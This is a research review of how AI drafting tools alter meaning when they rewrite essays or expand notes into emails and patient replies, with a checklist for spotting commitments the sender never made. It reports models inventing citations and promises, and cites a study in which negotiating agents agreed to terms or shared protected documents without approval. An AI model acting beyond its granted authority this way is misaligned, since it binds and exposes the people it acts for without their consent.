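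The paper's introduction says that models roughly doubled both positive and negative sentiment, but these figures don't support that claim. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the changes in word classes were even larger when the models completed or expanded essays.

Completion and expansion also moved the essays furthest on the embedding map. With expert comments, the average shift for expansion was 0.199 for Claude Haiku, 0.354 for Gemini and 0.383 for GPT-5 mini. Without the comments, GPT-5 mini moved essays by 0.361 when expanding, 0.240 when making "minimal" edits and 0.051 when correcting grammar.

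The middle figure is less alarming than its "minimal" label suggests, because the instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a complete rewrite. The claim that even grammar corrections alter meaning also needs qualifying, because it is strongest where the models were given the expert's comments. Many of those comments were about content, so following them meant changing more than the grammar. On a measure of how far the vocabulary departed from the original, grammar corrections scored 0.19 to 0.28 without the comments and 0.32 to 0.48 with them. The students' own revisions centred on 0.2 to 0.3.

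But the distance can be small even when the change is serious. One student wrote that because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The first change reverses the student's reason, and the second makes the conclusion firmer.

### What expansion did to individual essays

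The appendix prints several expanded essays in full, and they show changes that do not appear in the averages. One student complained that "half of the time of the police officer is wasted" on traffic. In Claude Haiku's expansion, officers "dedicate approximately half their working hours" to it. The student was exaggerating to make a point, but the model's version reads like a statistic. Gemini instead made the claim vaguer, writing "a significant portion".

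Another student argued that self-driving cars might be beneficial one day "but not right now". Claude Haiku kept the position but used more alarming language, turning lost jobs into "catastrophic job losses" that might trigger a recession. GPT-5 mini described broad adoption as "premature" but added a counterargument, called it persuasive, and recommended "a middle path" of "aggressive, targeted pilots". The student hadn't proposed any pilots. Expert comments may have prompted the counterargument, though the student's own revision doesn't contain one.

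One model therefore made the student sound more strident and the other more moderate. An average across models could show no change in certainty, so evaluators should report the size of each model's shift as well as its direction.

Students' essays contain far more of the writer's tone and opinions than notes do. These models altered positions that the essays stated, so they would presumably have even more influence over positions that a note only hints at. This is an inference, because the study included no notes. Each test used essays on a single topic, and the models were small and well behind the strongest of late 2026. Van Nuenen's models were the leading ones of early 2026 and changed style in similar ways, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the changes in style, though it may explain some of the reversed arguments.

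### A milder verdict on the same essays

Huber and Niklaus also used these students' essays, among other collections, and concluded that rewriting left the meaning intact. They asked models to improve arguments, and their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B. The model mostly merged and condensed sentences and seldom added or deleted whole ones. Sentiment in the English texts became slightly more negative overall, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found more positive words and more negative ones. Both findings can be true, because a sentiment score measures the balance between positive and negative language and can fall while both kinds of word become more common. The rest of the disagreement probably reflects different models and instructions, and the lack of human checks in either study for changed claims in each argument.

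When asked to improve texts, models shortened the longer ones by 5% to 37% on average but lengthened a collection of very short arguments by about 40%, apparently to fill in detail. This is the most relevant result for notes, because it shows that models can expand a very short text even when asked to improve it.

Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of ten texts from each collection. Where an author had cited sources, the model sometimes invented further references. A claim-by-claim check would count these as additions, but they also change the tone by making the author sound better informed and more certain. Models rated the rewritten arguments as more persuasive in nearly every case, and the rating included no penalty for fictitious citations, so invented references may even improve a score.

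### When the author wants the change

Many people use these tools because they want to sound different. Someone writing in a second language may want a more formal register, and someone who knows their emails sound brusque may want a warmer one. In a blind comparison for Huber and Niklaus, two reviewers preferred the rewritten arguments to the originals 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts.

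*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* makes a stronger case for the workplace. Players of a game wrote emails as a human resources officer. In one scenario, they had to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. Across the game, 23.5% of the emails that people wrote alone achieved their goal. In the private office scenario, emails that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote alone succeeded 40% of the time, while their rewrites of people's emails nearly always succeeded. The rewrites were warmer and more formal, and the players presumably wanted to succeed. However, GPT-4o both played the employee and judged the outcome, so the results show what works on a language model. Human readers can find the same warmth excessive, as some physicians do with the "overly nice" tone of drafted replies to patients.

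A tone shift therefore counts as drift only if it departs from what the author wanted, and evaluators can't determine that from the text alone. The author's earlier emails show how they usually write, which they may want to change. Satisfaction with the result isn't enough either, since the heavy users in the trial were satisfied with essays that they said were not in their voice. The most useful evidence is a short statement of the tone the author wants, given before the model writes anything, such as "friendlier than I usually am, but firm about the deadline". Evaluators can then check the draft's warmth and firmness separately against that statement.

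Without such an answer, warmth is a risky default. The researchers behind the game point out that an angry customer may get through to a bureaucratic company only with very strong wording. When they asked a Qwen model to make emails blunt and informal, it couldn't until they supplied human-written examples. A sender complaining to the vendor about late data for the third time may need to show their annoyance, and a courteous draft would misrepresent them even if every reader rated it the better email.

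## Finding promises the sender did not make

A claim-by-claim check gives equal weight to all seven additions in the draft to Priya. If the draft is wrong that the vendor's data were incomplete, the sender can correct the error in one line. The assurance that "we are taking steps to make sure this does not happen again" is harder to take back, because someone has to either take those steps or tell Priya that none were taken.

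In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle sorts what people do with sentences into five kinds. Representatives state how things are. Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to a future course of action. Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, convey an attitude toward something the speaker takes as given. Declarations bring about what they describe, as "I resign" does.

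A statement has to match the world, but a promise requires someone to make the world match it. Searle calls this difference direction of fit. In an example he borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up identical. If the detective has written "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct the list, as with a false statement. If the shopper's own list says "bacon" and he comes home with pork chops, he can't fix the mistake by editing the list.

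Attribution and entailment tests suit lists like the detective's. When applied to a promise, they show whether the notes mention an action, not whether the sender committed to doing it. Suppose the sender had ended the notes to Priya with "fix vendor process" as a personal reminder. A draft that told Priya "we will fix our vendor process" would pass these tests, and the sender would have made a promise by accident. Searle points out that a promise expresses an intention even when the speaker has none, so Priya could reasonably make plans based on it.

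### A checklist for commitments

Six kinds of commitment are worth looking for separately:

| Item | Test | In the draft to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit promise | Does the sentence name an action that the sender now has to complete? | "I will keep you updated" |
| Sharpened deadline | Has a date become earlier, more exact or firmer, or has a condition disappeared? | "by end of day Friday" |
| Offer | If the recipient answered "yes, please", would the sender have to do something? | None |
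| Admission of fault | Does the sentence take for granted that the sender's side did something wrong? | "I am sorry to say", read with the last sentence |
| Claim of authority | Does the sentence work only if the sender can decide the matter or speak for others? | "we are taking steps" |
| Obligation on the recipient | Would the recipient feel late or uncooperative for ignoring it? | "by Wednesday" |

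A yes to any of these leads to a further question, which only the sender can answer: did you choose this?

The first test adapts a question from *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (Azarbonyad, Sim and White, 2019), in which annotators judged whether a sentence contained "a specific action that the sender must complete or is obliged to do". The test works well for "I will send you the report". "I will keep you updated" is vaguer, but *Smart To-Do* (2020), which describes a system that turns emails into to-do items, explicitly counts keeping others informed as a commitment.

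For deadlines and conditions, it helps to write a promise out in parts. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, a study of chatbots that promise things they have no means of doing, use the form

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩,

in which *x* owes *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the time *δ*, unless *ρ* releases them. A draft can alter any of these parts without inventing a new action. If the notes had read "Friday if vendor delivers" and the draft promised Friday outright, *φ* would have vanished. In the actual draft, *δ* has narrowed from "Friday" to "by end of day Friday". That is a small change if the sender meant to deliver the report on Friday anyway. If "Friday now" was the date by which Priya's numbers are due, the whole promise is the model's.

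"We are taking steps" changes *x*, because the sender is now speaking for colleagues who may know nothing about it. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result in the theory of commitments, that one agent cannot directly commit another. Readers don't always apply that rule, and Priya may assume that the sender has checked. The same test covers sentences such as "your extension is approved", which Searle calls declarations. They need a speaker in the right position. Language models that act for people sometimes exceed their authority. In *Faithful Delegates?* (2026), 17 open models negotiated for a simulated client. Depending on the model, they agreed to something or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. Those agents acted alone, so the rates don't apply to drafts that a person reads before sending.

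The apology is the hardest item to judge. An expressive, such as an apology, presupposes that its subject is true. Someone who apologises for stepping on your toe takes for granted that they stepped on it. "I am sorry to say that the Q3 report is running late" presupposes only the delay, which is in the notes. But the email ends by promising to prevent a repeat, which suggests that the sender's side could have prevented this delay. Together, the two sentences come closer to an admission than either does alone, so an evaluator who judges each unit separately will probably miss the implication.

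### What one physician changed before sending

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a trial at UC San Diego Health, includes both a model's draft reply to a patient and the reply the physician sent. The patient had written about a prescription, a recent COVID vaccination and possible lab tests. The two replies show how a real sender dealt with commitments that a model had drafted.

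| Subject | Draft | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | "I'll make sure to add that information to your chart" | "when you come in, we can add that information to your chart" |
| Prescription | The physician can write a new one for the 1.75 mg dose, but recommends an appointment to discuss it | The physician is worried about the strength and asks for the patient's thoughts on the dose and its side effects |
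| Lab tests | The physician will review the records and tell the patient if any are needed before the appointment | The physician has reviewed the records and thinks none are needed, but leaves it up to the patient |

The first promise became conditional on a visit, and the second became a question. The physician fulfilled the third before replying, so it was no longer a promise. The opening pleasantries stayed word for word, as did most of a commitment to discuss two other vaccines at the next appointment, which was presumably acceptable as written.

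The prescription also shows why offers need their own test. "I can write a new prescription for that dosage" grammatically describes what the physician is able to do. Tang and colleagues exclude such statements, giving "I can set reminders" as an example, which makes sense for a chatbot listing its features. But a patient who has just said that the pharmacy stocks the dose will probably read the physician's sentence as an offer, even though the draft goes on to recommend an appointment.

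Another draft in the study could create an expectation without promising anything. The draft, written for a patient with elbow pain, mentioned that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician replied that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and asked for an examination first. A patient who received the draft might have arrived expecting an x-ray.

The researchers selected these examples, and the physicians gave the model no notes, so the examples show the kinds of commitment a draft can contain but not how common they are. A good reply often needs a promise, provided the clinic intends to keep it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of clinicians' own replies at a large US academic hospital into 67 categories, including "promise of future patient contact". Their example is "We'll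 reach out after we receive the results."

No published study appears to measure how often models add commitments when they expand notes. The closest figure comes from *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), in which two physicians reviewed 201 drafted replies to patients and found that 39 (19.4%) proposed premature or inappropriate next steps. Some drafts also misdescribed how the clinic works, which can amount to a promise on a colleague's behalf. But an inappropriate next step may be only bad advice rather than a promise. The drafts also came from a tool based on GPT-3.5, and the model again had no notes to expand.

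A count of promises in expanded notes would also need a human baseline, since people make promises in emails they write without a model. In Azarbonyad and colleagues' data from the energy company Enron, annotators marked 3,337 of 65,398 sentences as commitments, or about 5%. The true share was probably slightly lower, because the researchers had picked 4,000 of the sentences as likely to contain a commitment.

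### Detecting commitments automatically

Software for finding promises in email is more than twenty years old. In *Learning to Classify Email into "Speech Acts"* (2004), Cohen, Carvalho and Mitchell adapted Searle's categories to workplace email. For example, "Let's do lunch" is both a request and a commitment, so they gave such messages a single label, "propose". Two annotators agreed reasonably well on which messages contained a commitment (kappa 0.72). The best of four classifiers reached an F1 score of only 0.47 for commitments, compared with 0.69 for requests.

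Later systems did better with more data. Azarbonyad and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of about 0.8 when trained and tested on emails from the same company, but only 0.73 to 0.76 when tested on emails from a different company. *Smart To-Do* reports a precision of 86% and a recall of 84%.

Classifiers like these rely on stock phrases. The most telling in the Enron emails included "I will", "I'll", "we will" and "let you know". A classifier that had learned these phrases would probably flag "I will send you the report" and "I will keep you updated", but it could easily miss "we are taking steps", which names no specific action and is worded as a report of something already under way.

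Tang and colleagues instead use a current language model to judge whether a chatbot's response contains a commitment about the future. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall was 0.69, so it missed about three in ten of the responses in which annotators had found a commitment. Those misses were tolerable in a study of how often chatbots make empty promises, because they could only lower the estimate. They matter more to someone about to send an email, and reading a false alarm would do that person little harm.

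The detector would also need new instructions to find promises the sender did not make. It currently ignores emails drafted for a user, reasonably, because any promise in them commits the person who sends them, not the chatbot. The results also depend heavily on definitions. When Tang and colleagues compared their detector with an older collection of dialogues labelled for commissives, it found only 20% of the labelled sentences, largely because those labels also covered accepting and declining offers.

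People may not be much better at this. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe a system at Airbnb that summarises support conversations. They compared human annotators and a GPT-4o judge with an expert auditor on 522 cases. The annotators had an F1 of 0.333 and GPT-4o had 0.467 when judging whether a summary had captured what the support agent promised. Their scores were 0.642 and 0.727 when judging whether it had captured the customer's problem. Both were right about commitments in 96.5% of cases, so the low F1 scores depend on a small number of difficult cases. A six-sentence email is also much easier to check than a long support conversation. The sender of a message that short should go through the checklist personally and use a detector only as a second check.

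### When an emailed statement is legally binding

Most promises in office email have no legal force, but some do. *Court finds informal WhatsApp messages led to binding agreement* (2025), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that a contract under English law requires an offer, acceptance, consideration (something of value from each side), definite terms and an intention to create legal relations. It does not require a formal document. In *Jaevee Homes v Fincham*, the case the article discusses, the court found that WhatsApp messages had formed a contract.

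*DAZN v Coupang*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in 2025, is closer to the problem of expanded notes. DAZN, a sports streaming company, was selling rights to show the FIFA Club World Cup in South Korea. Coupang emailed an offer, and DAZN replied, "I am pleased to accept Coupang Play's offer", adding that it would start drafting a contract. A third party then offered more. According to Birketts' *Digital negotiations lessons learned from DAZN v Coupang*, DAZN argued that its reply was not an unequivocal acceptance and that neither side intended to be bound before signing a formal contract.

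DAZN lost in the High Court and on appeal when it disputed that its emails with Coupang had formed a binding contract. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Bullet points may be binding even if formal documentation is to follow* reports that five bullet points in Coupang's email covered the essential terms. The courts found that the deal was not "subject to contract", a phrase that keeps an agreement from binding anyone until they sign. Haynes Boone's *Text like the world is watching creating a binding contract* notes that the trial judge read the two emails in the context of other WhatsApp messages and telephone conversations.

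Suppose a manager's notes read "price ok, contract to follow", and a model expands them to "I am pleased to accept your offer. We will send you the contract shortly." An evaluator could reasonably label the acceptance as inferable from "price ok", but the manager may have meant only that the price was no longer an obstacle. The draft would score well on precision, but sending it might conclude a deal the manager did not intend.

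Neither ruling settles what happens when a sender blames a model for the wording. BCLP's *Instant Messages, Lasting Commitments* (2025) takes the DAZN judgment as a reminder that the substance of a message is a primary consideration, however informal the channel. A manager who approved and sent the acceptance would therefore probably struggle to disown it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about AI-written statements, doesn't settle the question either. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares, but a chatbot had given that information directly to a passenger, without a person approving it first.

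The email to Priya is far from being a contract because it is a routine update that proposes no exchange. The risk to the sender is losing Priya's trust. Other countries apply different rules, and anyone whose emails discuss prices, terms or liability needs advice on those emails.

### Weighting additions by severity

A count of commitments still treats "I will keep you updated" and "I am pleased to accept your offer" as equals. A simple correction is to give each addition *i* a score for reliance, *r*, and one for cost, *c*, and add up the products:

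*S* = Σ *rᵢcᵢ*.

Reliance is 0 if nobody would act on the addition, 1 if the recipient might, 2 if the recipient would plan around it, and 3 if other people would also plan around it or could enforce it. Loss is what someone would suffer if the addition is wrong or the sender doesn't honour it: 0 for nothing, 1 for a few minutes' trouble, 3 for a day's work or a strained relationship, and 10 for serious money, legal liability or harm to health. Nobody has tested this proposed scale.

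Compare the original draft to Priya with this shorter one:

> Hi Priya, the Q3 report is late because of the vendor's data. I will send it on Friday, and we will cover any costs the delay causes your team. Please send me your headcount numbers.

By the same splitting rule, the new draft has six claim units, of which three are stated, two are inferable and one is added. Its strict precision is 50% and its lenient precision 83%, compared with 27% and 36% for the original. Severity gives the opposite ranking:

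| Draft | Addition | Reliance | Cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The sender is sorry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | The vendor's data were incomplete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Correcting them took longer than expected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Delivery by the end of Friday | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Numbers due by Wednesday | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Updates to follow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Steps to prevent a repeat | 2 | 3 | 6 |
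| | **Total** | | | **13** |
| Shorter | The sender's side will cover any costs | 3 | 10 | **30** |

The shorter draft would be much worse to send by mistake, even though it has one addition instead of seven. That added clause scores 30 points, while ten invented details about the vendor's spreadsheet, at 1 point each, would total 10.

However, the totals depend on the scale. If its maximum were 3 instead of 10, the shorter draft would score 9, and the original would again look worse. Evaluators should therefore fix the scale before they see any drafts, and report the largest single product alongside the total. In this example, the largest product is 6 for the original and either 9 or 30 for the shorter draft, so the shorter draft looks worse by this measure on both scales. The largest product also shows which clause the sender should read first.

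## What happens when people review and send drafts

An unwanted promise in a draft does no harm if the sender deletes it, so how much drift reaches the recipient depends on how people review drafts. Drafting tools in everyday use record what their users delete, change and keep.

### Expanding a prompt in an email app

Gmail's earlier writing aids include Smart Compose, which finishes a sentence the user has started, and Smart Reply, which suggests short answers. By early 2025, according to Zindulka and colleagues, both Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook could write a whole message. The user opens a pop-up over an empty draft, types a prompt, reads the result and inserts it, then edits it or sends it as it is. The prompt can be a few words of notes, so expansion is now a standard feature of email. When the user is replying to someone, the pop-up hides the incoming message, so they have to check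 the result against it from memory.

The mobile email study tested a copy of this design. Each participant used it to answer three emails, typed replies to three more by hand, and answered another three with an interface the researchers designed. With the copy of the standard design, participants typed a prompt before generating anything 82% of the time, so most of these replies were fairly close to expanded notes. They sent 77.8% of the drafts without editing them. When they edited, the changes averaged 65 characters, or about twelve words.

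However, participants rejected the first draft 28% of the time and generated another. They did this for 51% of the drafts generated without a prompt and 23% of those generated with one. One participant complained that the AI "seemed to resist wanting to offer access to my colleague". Corrections of this kind don't show up in the final text, so a log of edits wouldn't include them.

Replies written with the standard design missed a key point of the briefing 18% of the time, but the difference from hand-typed replies nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for replies generated without any input. People who typed even a short prompt mostly got their main point across. Nobody counted what the drafts added, so we can't tell how many unwanted claims were in the 77.8% of drafts sent unedited.

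That percentage is probably too high for real correspondence. The participants were paid, the recipients were fictional, and a poor reply had no consequences. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that people accepted text more readily than they would at work. Participants also rated their control over the content lower with AI, yet only five of the 126 preferred to write without it. People can notice a loss and still like the tool, like the heavy users who were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them.

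A smaller pilot gives some idea of what people change when they do edit. Seventeen people used an early version of the researchers' interface on their own phones for five days. On the screen where the model suggested individual sentences, the researchers counted 25 instances of participants removing text, 11 of adding information and 8 of changing details. On the next screen, which combined the sentences into a message, participants mainly reordered and merged sentences.

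### How clinicians use drafted replies

Hospital tools draft replies without notes from the clinician, so studies of them show how people review text but not how much a model adds to notes.

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran one of the first trials, at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, a random 25 received drafts immediately and the other 27 three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who hadn't volunteered served as a comparison group. Physicians with access could start each reply from the draft or from a blank reply. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised the time spent reading by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

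In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. Most adults read about four words a second, so five seconds is enough for roughly 20 words, while two drafts printed in the paper run to 103 and 160 words. But physicians may have dismissed many drafts at a glance, and any reading they did after opening a draft counted as reply time, where it could cancel out time saved on typing. The timings therefore don't show whether physicians skimmed the drafts they used or checked them line by line.

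The longer replies are also hard to interpret because some of the extra length may come from a disclosure notice rather than the model's additions. By default, replies that started from a draft included a sentence saying that part of the message "was generated automatically". With the physician's name, that sentence is about 90 characters long, while median reply lengths in the trial ranged from 210 to 304 characters. The published method doesn't mention excluding the notice from the count.

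Clinicians given the choice have mostly ignored the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They reported that 19.4% of drafts were used. This is probably a share of answered messages only, because 80% of messages got no reply, and 19.4% of all drafts would mean that nearly every reply had used one. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its prompts. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Replies went out 6.76% sooner, although each took slightly more steps. One likely reason for the low use, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, is the effort of reviewing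 a constant stream of text, much of it irrelevant.

Other early deployments had similar rates. Among the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of drafts in one, 17.5% in another and about 20% in a third. In the second, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. If both of that study's figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts that clinicians used went out more or less as the model wrote it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit the drafts.

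The contrast with the email study, where people sent more than three quarters of drafts untouched, probably has several causes. The clinicians were answering real patients, were responsible for the result, and had given the model no instructions. Someone expanding their own notes about a late report has given the model more information and has less at stake, so they are more likely to edit lightly.

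*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but by the study's main measure, fewer than half of those replies kept even a tenth of the draft's wording. Only 227 replies, or 25% of the total, reused a meaningful amount, which is close to the American figures. Use ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, though all specialties had the same prompts.

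The Dutch study compared each sent reply with its draft by counting shared words, using two standard scores, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, which gave very different results. Replies that started from a draft but kept little of it had a median BLEU-1 of 0.01 and a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58. Replies written from scratch still scored 0.16 on ROUGE-1, because answers to the same question share some words.

Word-overlap scores also can't show which words mattered. In the study's printed example, the draft suggests waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, and the clinician's reply advises waiting four. That change could matter more than anything else in the message, but it barely affects the word overlap. The clinician also added sympathy and good wishes.

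When Dutch clinicians used a substantial part of the draft, they took 53 seconds to begin replying, compared with 34 when they started from a blank page. The extra 19 seconds is enough time to read a 53-word draft, the median length for this group. They then spent 14 seconds less on writing, so the total time was about the same. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34.

Newer systems produce drafts that clinicians think need less work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated draft replies to 51 patient messages from early 2026 without knowing which system had written them. They judged that about 28% of the drafts from Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, needed no editing, compared with about 70% for two systems that the hospital ran itself.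 In those two systems, a separate model first retrieved relevant facts from the patient's records, and then GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reply.

Better access to the facts may explain much of this improvement, though the models and prompts also differed. The researchers had excluded messages that depended on information the models couldn't see, which is the kind of information that notes leave out. The ratings also record the edits clinicians expected to make rather than their actual edits. The researchers point out that a draft that seems to need no editing still has to be checked.

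### Estimating edits without an editor

Seegmiller and colleagues developed EditJudge, a method that estimates how much editing a draft would need from the reply a clinician wrote independently. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences and gives each one, with the full draft, to a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The model either copies out the part of the draft that conveys the same thing or answers that there is no match. The method then produces three counts:

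- *Expected matches* (EM) are the clinician's sentences that have a counterpart in the draft.
- *Expected additions* (EA) are the clinician's sentences that have none, so the clinician would have to write them.
- *Expected deletions* (ED) are the sentences left in the draft after the matching text has been taken out.

From these come

precision = EM / (EM + ED)

recall = EM / (EM + EA)

edit-F1 = 2EM / (2EM + ED + EA).

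Precision and recall here compare the draft with the person's own full reply, not with notes. The method therefore automates the process of having authors write out what they meant before they see the model's text.

Suppose the sender of the email to Priya had written, "The Q3 report is late. You will have it on Friday. Please send me your headcount numbers. Call me if that causes problems." The first three sentences have counterparts in the model's draft and the fourth doesn't, so EM is 3 and EA is 1. If the judge matches whole sentences, three sentences in the draft have no counterpart in the sender's version: the good wishes, the explanation about the vendor's data, and the closing promises. ED is then 3, precision is 3/6 (0.50), recall is 3/4 (0.75), and edit-F1 is 0.60.

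This calculation misses "by Wednesday" and "by end of day" because both are in sentences that matched. The real judge can make the same mistake. In one of its verified examples, a clinician asks whether the patient has eaten anything unusual, and the matching text in the draft asks about changes in diet "or experienced any significant stress". The question counts as matched even though the clinician hadn't asked about stress. Additions to expanded notes often share a sentence with something the author wrote, so EditJudge would undercount them unless it worked with smaller units.

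On one dataset, three small open models with no special training or guidance wrote replies with an average precision of 0.07, or about 13 sentences with no counterpart in the clinician's reply for every one that matched. Four nurses wrote the clinician replies, with ample time to give what they considered ideal answers. Precision was 0.06 against 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients during their work, so the ideal conditions don't explain the low score.

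It would be a mistake to read 0.07 as meaning that 93% of the text was wrong. An unmatched sentence may be true, useful and welcome, and the clinician simply didn't write it. To find out how much of this is ordinary variation, Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and scored each one's replies as if they were drafts for the others. The messages came from a second dataset of 100 partly synthetic patient messages, on which the researchers also tested larger models:

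| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small open models | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with eight themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If a qualified clinician's reply were judged as a draft for a colleague, about three quarters of it would count as text to delete. For example, when a patient asked about weeks of itchy eyes, one clinician said to call the office if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Another also told the patient to go to the emergency department for sudden shortness of breath, changes in vision or chest pain. Neither reply is wrong, but each would score lower as a draft for the other clinician.

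By edit-F1, the best drafts from Gemini and Claude were about as useful to a clinician as a colleague's reply. They covered considerably more of what the clinician wanted to say than the colleague's reply did, but they also included more text that the clinician hadn't written. The themes in the last Gemini prompt were types of content found in good replies, such as empathy and follow-up questions. Seegmiller and colleagues write that this prompt helped all three larger models, but in their results Claude's edit-F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

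The extra text often included medical assessments and treatment plans. Averaged over the three datasets, 89% of the small models' replies offered an assessment and 82% a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies. Only 2% of the models' replies included a question about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians'. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a message from a 32-year-old woman who had constant nausea and was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The invented explanation in the email to Priya is a similar mistake, because the model supplied a plausible cause where a person would have asked for one.

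Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. This assumes deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one, and it leaves out the time spent reading the draft and deciding what to delete. No clinician edited these drafts, and the hospital didn't use the models for live messages. Dartmouth's article warns that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but measuring that time is still planned for future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

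### Whether reviewers notice errors

The deployment studies record what clinicians changed, but not what they should have changed. Biro and colleagues addressed this gap with a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

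PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of these four drafts. On average, each physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous message unchanged.

Physicians also left errors in drafts they edited. At least 13 physicians sent each error, but at most nine of the 20 sent any one of those drafts unedited. So for each of the four drafts, at least four physicians changed something else and left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that someone checked the whole message.

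Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said that they trusted the tool's performance and 75% that the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. The experiment was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than in a clinic because the patients were fictional, or more careful because they knew that someone was studying their work.

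The results could be too pessimistic for expanded notes, because the errors are different. Recognising a blood clot from a patient's description takes medical judgement, while the sender of the email to Priya already knows what went wrong with the vendor's data and has a good chance of noticing if the draft gives the wrong cause. This advantage is much smaller for "by Wednesday" or "I will keep you updated", because neither contradicts anything the sender knows. To catch these additions, the sender would have to stop and ask whether they had decided on them.

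### Using edits as a measure

Edits are attractive evidence because the person whose intent matters makes them during normal work. In the 62,811 sections of medical records that Zhou and colleagues compared, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939, an average of 3.4 deletions and 2.6 insertions per section. The analysis excluded sections where the clinician's version was empty. Clinicians may have deleted some of these entirely, in which case the true number of deletions is higher.

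If people deleted sentences only because they didn't want them, the deletions would set a floor on the amount of unwanted content. Suppose reviewers remove *r* unwanted additions from a set of drafts and catch a share *q* of all those present. The drafts then contained

*u* = *r* / *q*

unwanted additions, and *u* − *r* of them went out. If senders strike 20 unwanted additions from 100 drafts and catch every one, the total is 20. If they catch only a third, as Biro and colleagues' physicians did with medical errors, the drafts contained 60 and the recipients received 40. Nobody has measured *q* for expanded notes, so an edit log gives only the floor of 20.

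Even the lower bound is uncertain, because people also delete text for other reasons. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, who said they edited to correct mistakes and make the text more precise, but also to reduce legal risk and meet billing rules. Someone sending an office email might cut a sentence they intended because the message was too long.

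*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI-written summaries of hospital stays, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from "personal" edits, which reflect an individual's style or threshold for detail. One of its example edits is removing speculation about possible diagnoses. The distinction is useful for improving a model that many people share. It matters less for measuring drift, because a promise the sender didn't intend is drift even if every other sender would have made it.

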